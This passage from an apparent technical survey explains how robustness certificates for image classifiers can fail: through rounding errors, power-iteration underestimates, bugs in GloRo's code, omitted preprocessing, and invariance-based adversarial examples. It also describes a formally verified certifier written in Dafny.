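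The simplest estimate, which takes the average confidence as the predicted accuracy, fails even more clearly on the house numbers. It would predict 80% accuracy for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network on these pictures, although none of the network's ten classes is a digit.

Labeling a modest number of inputs from the new source avoids these problems. With 1,000 inputs chosen at random, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that the true accuracy on that source is at most 3.9 percentage points below the measured accuracy. This bound requires no assumption about how the two sources differ, but it holds only until the source changes again.

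## Audits of programs that issue robustness certificates

The margin theorem assumes exact real arithmetic, but the program that computes a certified radius rounds its numbers and may contain bugs. Several research groups have found inputs, and even networks, for which such programs report a radius that is too large. A correct radius can also mislead if the calculation omits part of the deployed system, or if a change to the input within that radius alters its true class.

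### Rounding errors

Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of leading digits, about 16 decimal digits in the common 64-bit format. Results can therefore depend on the order of operations. Adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, because the sum has 17 digits and is rounded to 10¹⁶. Subtracting 10¹⁶ from itself before adding 1 gives the correct answer, 1.

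Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, used such rounding errors to build an attack. For a linear classifier, the certified radius equals the distance to the decision boundary, so rounding it up even slightly can put differently classified points inside the certified region. The attack moves the input straight towards the boundary by the computed radius, then tries many neighbouring floating-point values. It succeeded more than 50% of the time against random linear classifiers, up to 23% against a support vector machine on MNIST, and up to 15% against a neural network. These rates are based on the computed size of the change to the input, which may itself be rounded down. The attack still sometimes succeeded, though less often, when a proven upper bound on that size had to be within the radius.

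Some of these changes are smaller than the radius only in the 13th decimal place, so an attacker who can make slightly larger changes gains almost nothing from them. But the errors can also be large. Subtracting a small constant from every radius is not a safe remedy, because the error depends on the data and on the number of operations. Jin and colleagues report that attacks are possible even after subtracting 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic, which rounds lower limits down and upper limits up.

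Interval arithmetic bounds the scores that exact arithmetic would give, but the deployed network rounds, and different machines may round differently. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks whose behaviour depends on the order or precision of a machine's operations. For example, a unit that computes 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ could switch on a hidden behaviour only on machines that add from left to right. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had earlier reported counterexamples to the proofs of two verifiers.

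The margin theorem can account for rounding error if that error has a proven bound. If every computed score is within η of its exact value, rounding can change the margin by up to 2η at the original input and another 2η at the changed one, so the computed margin must exceed √2 · L · ε + 4η. With L = 1, ε = 0.141 and η = 0.001, this raises the required margin from about 0.200 to about 0.204. It is difficult to prove a value of η that holds for a large network on every machine that may run it.

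### Estimating a norm from below or from above

Programs that multiply the layers' spectral norms to bound the Lipschitz constant L often estimate each norm by *power iteration*. It starts with a random vector v and repeatedly multiplies it by MᵀM, where M is the layer's weight matrix. The vector turns towards the direction that M stretches most, and ‖Mv‖/‖v‖ is the estimate of the norm. M stretches no vector by more than its spectral norm, so the estimate approaches the norm from below and is too small if the program stops early.

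Dividing the margin by an underestimated L inflates the radius. If each of ten layers has a norm of 2.0 and the program estimates 1.8, the product is 357 instead of 1,024, and the reported radius is 2.9 times what the theorem allows. That radius may still be smaller than the true input margin, because layer products are usually loose upper bounds, but the calculation does not prove it.

*Gram iteration* approaches the spectral norm of a matrix M from above. It replaces M with MᵀM n times, squaring the spectral norm each time. It then takes the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), which is never smaller than the spectral norm. The 2ⁿ-th root of that Frobenius norm is an upper bound on the spectral norm of the original matrix.

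The table compares the two methods on a matrix that doubles the first of two numbers and leaves the second unchanged, so its norm is 2. Power iteration starts from the vector (1, 3).

| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.140 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.709 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.974 | 2.001 |
| 3 | 1.998 | 2.000002 |

If power iteration started from (0, 1) instead, its estimate would stay at 1. Gram iteration has no starting vector, and stopping it early only makes the certified radius smaller than necessary. However, each step multiplies whole matrices, which takes much more computation than multiplying a matrix by a vector.

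### Faults in GloRo's reference code

In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) examined the published code for GloRo, the method that adds an abstention class. The code uses power iteration, and they found two bugs and a rounding problem that can make it certify unstable answers.

One bug affects layers with small weights. After each step of power iteration, the program should rescale the vector to length 1. To avoid dividing by zero, it divides by the length plus 10⁻⁹. If the vector is much shorter than 10⁻⁹, the rescaled vector is far too short, and the error builds up over the steps. For a layer with a single weight of 0.00001, the program estimated a norm of about 0.0000094 instead of 0.00001.

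To exploit this bug, Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy and repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer while doubling those of the last. This has no meaningful effect on the network's Lipschitz constants, but the program's estimates of them became tiny, and it reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% on the 10,000 test images at an L2 radius of 1.58. Attacks within this radius succeeded on 8,682 of the certified images, so at most 13.2% of the test images can be stable at that radius. Brau and colleagues write that the attacks succeeded on a greater share than 98.42%, but 8,682 is 86.8% of the test images.

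The other bug concerns ties. GloRo computes the abstention class's score from the classes other than the predicted one, but the code leaves out every class whose score equals the highest. If all the scores are equal, no classes remain to compare, and the program certifies the answer at any radius even though the input lies on the boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can use gradient descent to find an input for which all the scores are zero. The attack worked on networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures.

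The rounding problem occurs with weights of about 10⁻³⁸, close to the smallest numbers that the 32-bit format can store at full precision. The program then computes a Lipschitz constant of 0 and certifies every answer at every radius.

All these failures require unusual weights or inputs. On three networks trained normally with GloRo, the program's certified shares exceeded those of a verified program by at most 0.30 percentage points. The danger is therefore greater for someone who downloads a network with an advertised certified accuracy than for someone who trains their own.

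### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler and colleagues wrote the verified program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The programmer specifies what each procedure requires and guarantees, and Dafny checks that the code meets this specification for all permitted inputs. The main guarantee is that if the program certifies a list of scores at radius ε, the classifier gives the same answer for any input that produces those scores and for every other input within ε of it.

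For each pair of classes, the program first computes a limit on how fast one class's lead over the other can shrink as the input changes. This limit has the same form as the sharper limit of Tsuzuku and colleagues. The program starts from the last layer and multiplies by the norm of one earlier layer at a time, and Dafny checks that the limit stays valid after each multiplication. To certify an answer, the program then only has to check that its lead over every other class exceeds ε times the corresponding limit.

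The program represents every number as an exact fraction. Gram iteration would soon produce fractions with enormous numbers of digits, so the program rescales the matrix at each step, truncates its entries to 16 decimal places and adds an upper bound on the resulting error. It computes square roots with Heron's method, which approaches the answer from above. For √2, it gives 2, 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.41422, all of which are too large. The proof assumes some standard mathematical facts, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and two facts about matrix norms.

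| Data | L2 radius | Accuracy | Certified | Certified and correct | Time to compute the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.74% | 95.40% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 89.1% | 83.65% | 79.54% | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 46.12% | 35.95% | 19 hours |

Once the program has computed the limits, each certificate takes about 8 milliseconds. Verification lowers certified accuracy very little, since GloRo's own program gives nearly the same figures for these networks. On MNIST, attacks put an upper bound of about 97.5% on the share of stable answers, so the certified 95.74% is close to the best possible. The CIFAR-10 result is far below LipNeXt's 73.2% at the same radius mainly because the verified program handles only a simple type of network, with ReLU units and no convolutions or offsets.

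The proof also assumes that the network itself runs in exact arithmetic, so it does not cover the rounding that Szász and colleagues exploit. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses this problem.

### Low-precision training

Rounding matters more for networks trained at low precision. Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt in bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose rounding can change a number by up to 0.4%. They had to train the older LiResNet with 32-bit numbers because some of its values occasionally became too large for stable training in bfloat16. LipNeXt's certificates rely on orthogonal weight matrices. Training restores the matrices' orthogonality, but Hu and colleagues give no bound on the numerical error that remains.

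If rounding let each of 32 layers lengthen a vector by 0.4%, the network's Lipschitz constant L could be as high as 1.13, and a radius computed with L = 1 would be 13% too large. The real error may be much smaller, because rounding errors partly cancel. An auditor could apply Gram iteration to the finished weights to bound how much they lengthen a vector, but this would not cover rounding while the network runs. Storing the final scores in bfloat16 can by itself add an error of 0.004 to scores between 1 and 2.

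### Where the certificate begins and ends

A certificate from a sound program usually applies to the numbers that enter the network, so an auditor has to check how the photograph or recording is processed before that point. Suppose a system shrinks a photograph by averaging blocks of 10 by 10 pixels. Averaging reduces the L2 norm of any change at least tenfold, so a radius of 0.141 at the network guarantees a radius of 1.41 in the original photograph. If the system instead keeps one pixel from each block, an attacker can change just those pixels, and the radius stays at 0.141. If it also multiplies every colour value by 4 to increase the contrast, the radius falls to 0.035.

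Some processing steps leave no useful radius. In older speech recognisers, for example, slight noise in silent frames can change the log energies almost without limit. A program that crops a face from a photograph may also select a different part of the picture after a tiny change. The auditor has to include such steps in the bound or restrict the claim to the processed input.

The steps after the network matter too. Certifying each frame in a speech recogniser does not certify the transcript, because the decoder chooses a transcript by adding up scores over many frames. If the correct transcript leads by 0.5 and a change to the input reduces that lead by 0.01 in each of 100 frames, the decoder chooses a different one, even if the highest-scoring sound in every frame stays the same.

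The auditor also needs to know the norm, the radius and the scale of the inputs, such as 0 to 1 or 0 to 255. For example, an L2 radius of 1.58 on MNIST guarantees an L-infinity radius of only 0.056. The auditor also needs to know whether a reported share of certified inputs counts only correct answers. In the CIFAR-10 test of the verified program, about 10% of the images had a certificate for a wrong answer.

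### When the true class changes inside the certified region

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered images so that people saw a different class but the classifier's answer stayed the same. They call these images *invariance-based* adversarial examples.

Researchers tested whether changing MNIST test digits by at most 0.3 or 0.4 per pixel could make people see a different digit. For each of 100 digits, they searched for the most similar digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and automatically changed the original towards this match. They also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, mixed with unaltered digits. An attempt counted as a success if at least 70% of the people who saw the image gave it the same new label. With a limit of 0.3, 21% of the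 automatic attempts and 26% of the manual ones succeeded. With a limit of 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

One network had a proven accuracy of at least 87% on MNIST under L-infinity changes of up to 0.4. On the 100 images altered automatically within this limit, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but the new human labels 63% of the time. On the images altered by hand, it matched the human labels 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it relied on the assumption that every change within 0.4 preserves the class. This limit is very large, since at 0.5 an attacker can turn every digit into the same uniform grey.

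Training for robustness made this failure more common. On the images that people had relabelled at the 0.4 limit, an ordinary network agreed with people 51% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at 0.3 agreed 16% of the time. The sample was small, but in further tests agreement fell as the training limit grew, and even networks trained with limits below 0.1 did worse than the ordinary one. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had found a similar difference, with 38% for a robust classifier and 54% for an ordinary one.

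Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the problem, because MNIST contains only clean, centred digits. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the number of bright pixels predicts fairly well whether an MNIST digit is an 8, even after changes of 0.4, although it does not define an 8. Training on rotated and shifted digits improved agreement with people, but networks trained with large limits still did worse than the ordinary one. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) found that retraining on the altered images works better when people, rather than an algorithm, label them.

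A better measure of distance would solve the problem in principle, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as the classification task. Under an ideal measure, every image would be closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, so copying the label of the nearest example would classify perfectly. The L2 norm is far from this ideal. In one ImageNet picture, a change of norm 19 replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same norm was imperceptible.

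The largest radius in LipNeXt's ImageNet results is 1, so replacing a large object would take a change far outside the certified region. Replacing a small or faint object takes a much smaller change, so the auditor has to check the claimed radius on the system's own images. The auditor can have people label images altered as much as the radius allows. The radius is too large for an image if they see a new class, but even if they don't, another change of the same size might still alter the class.
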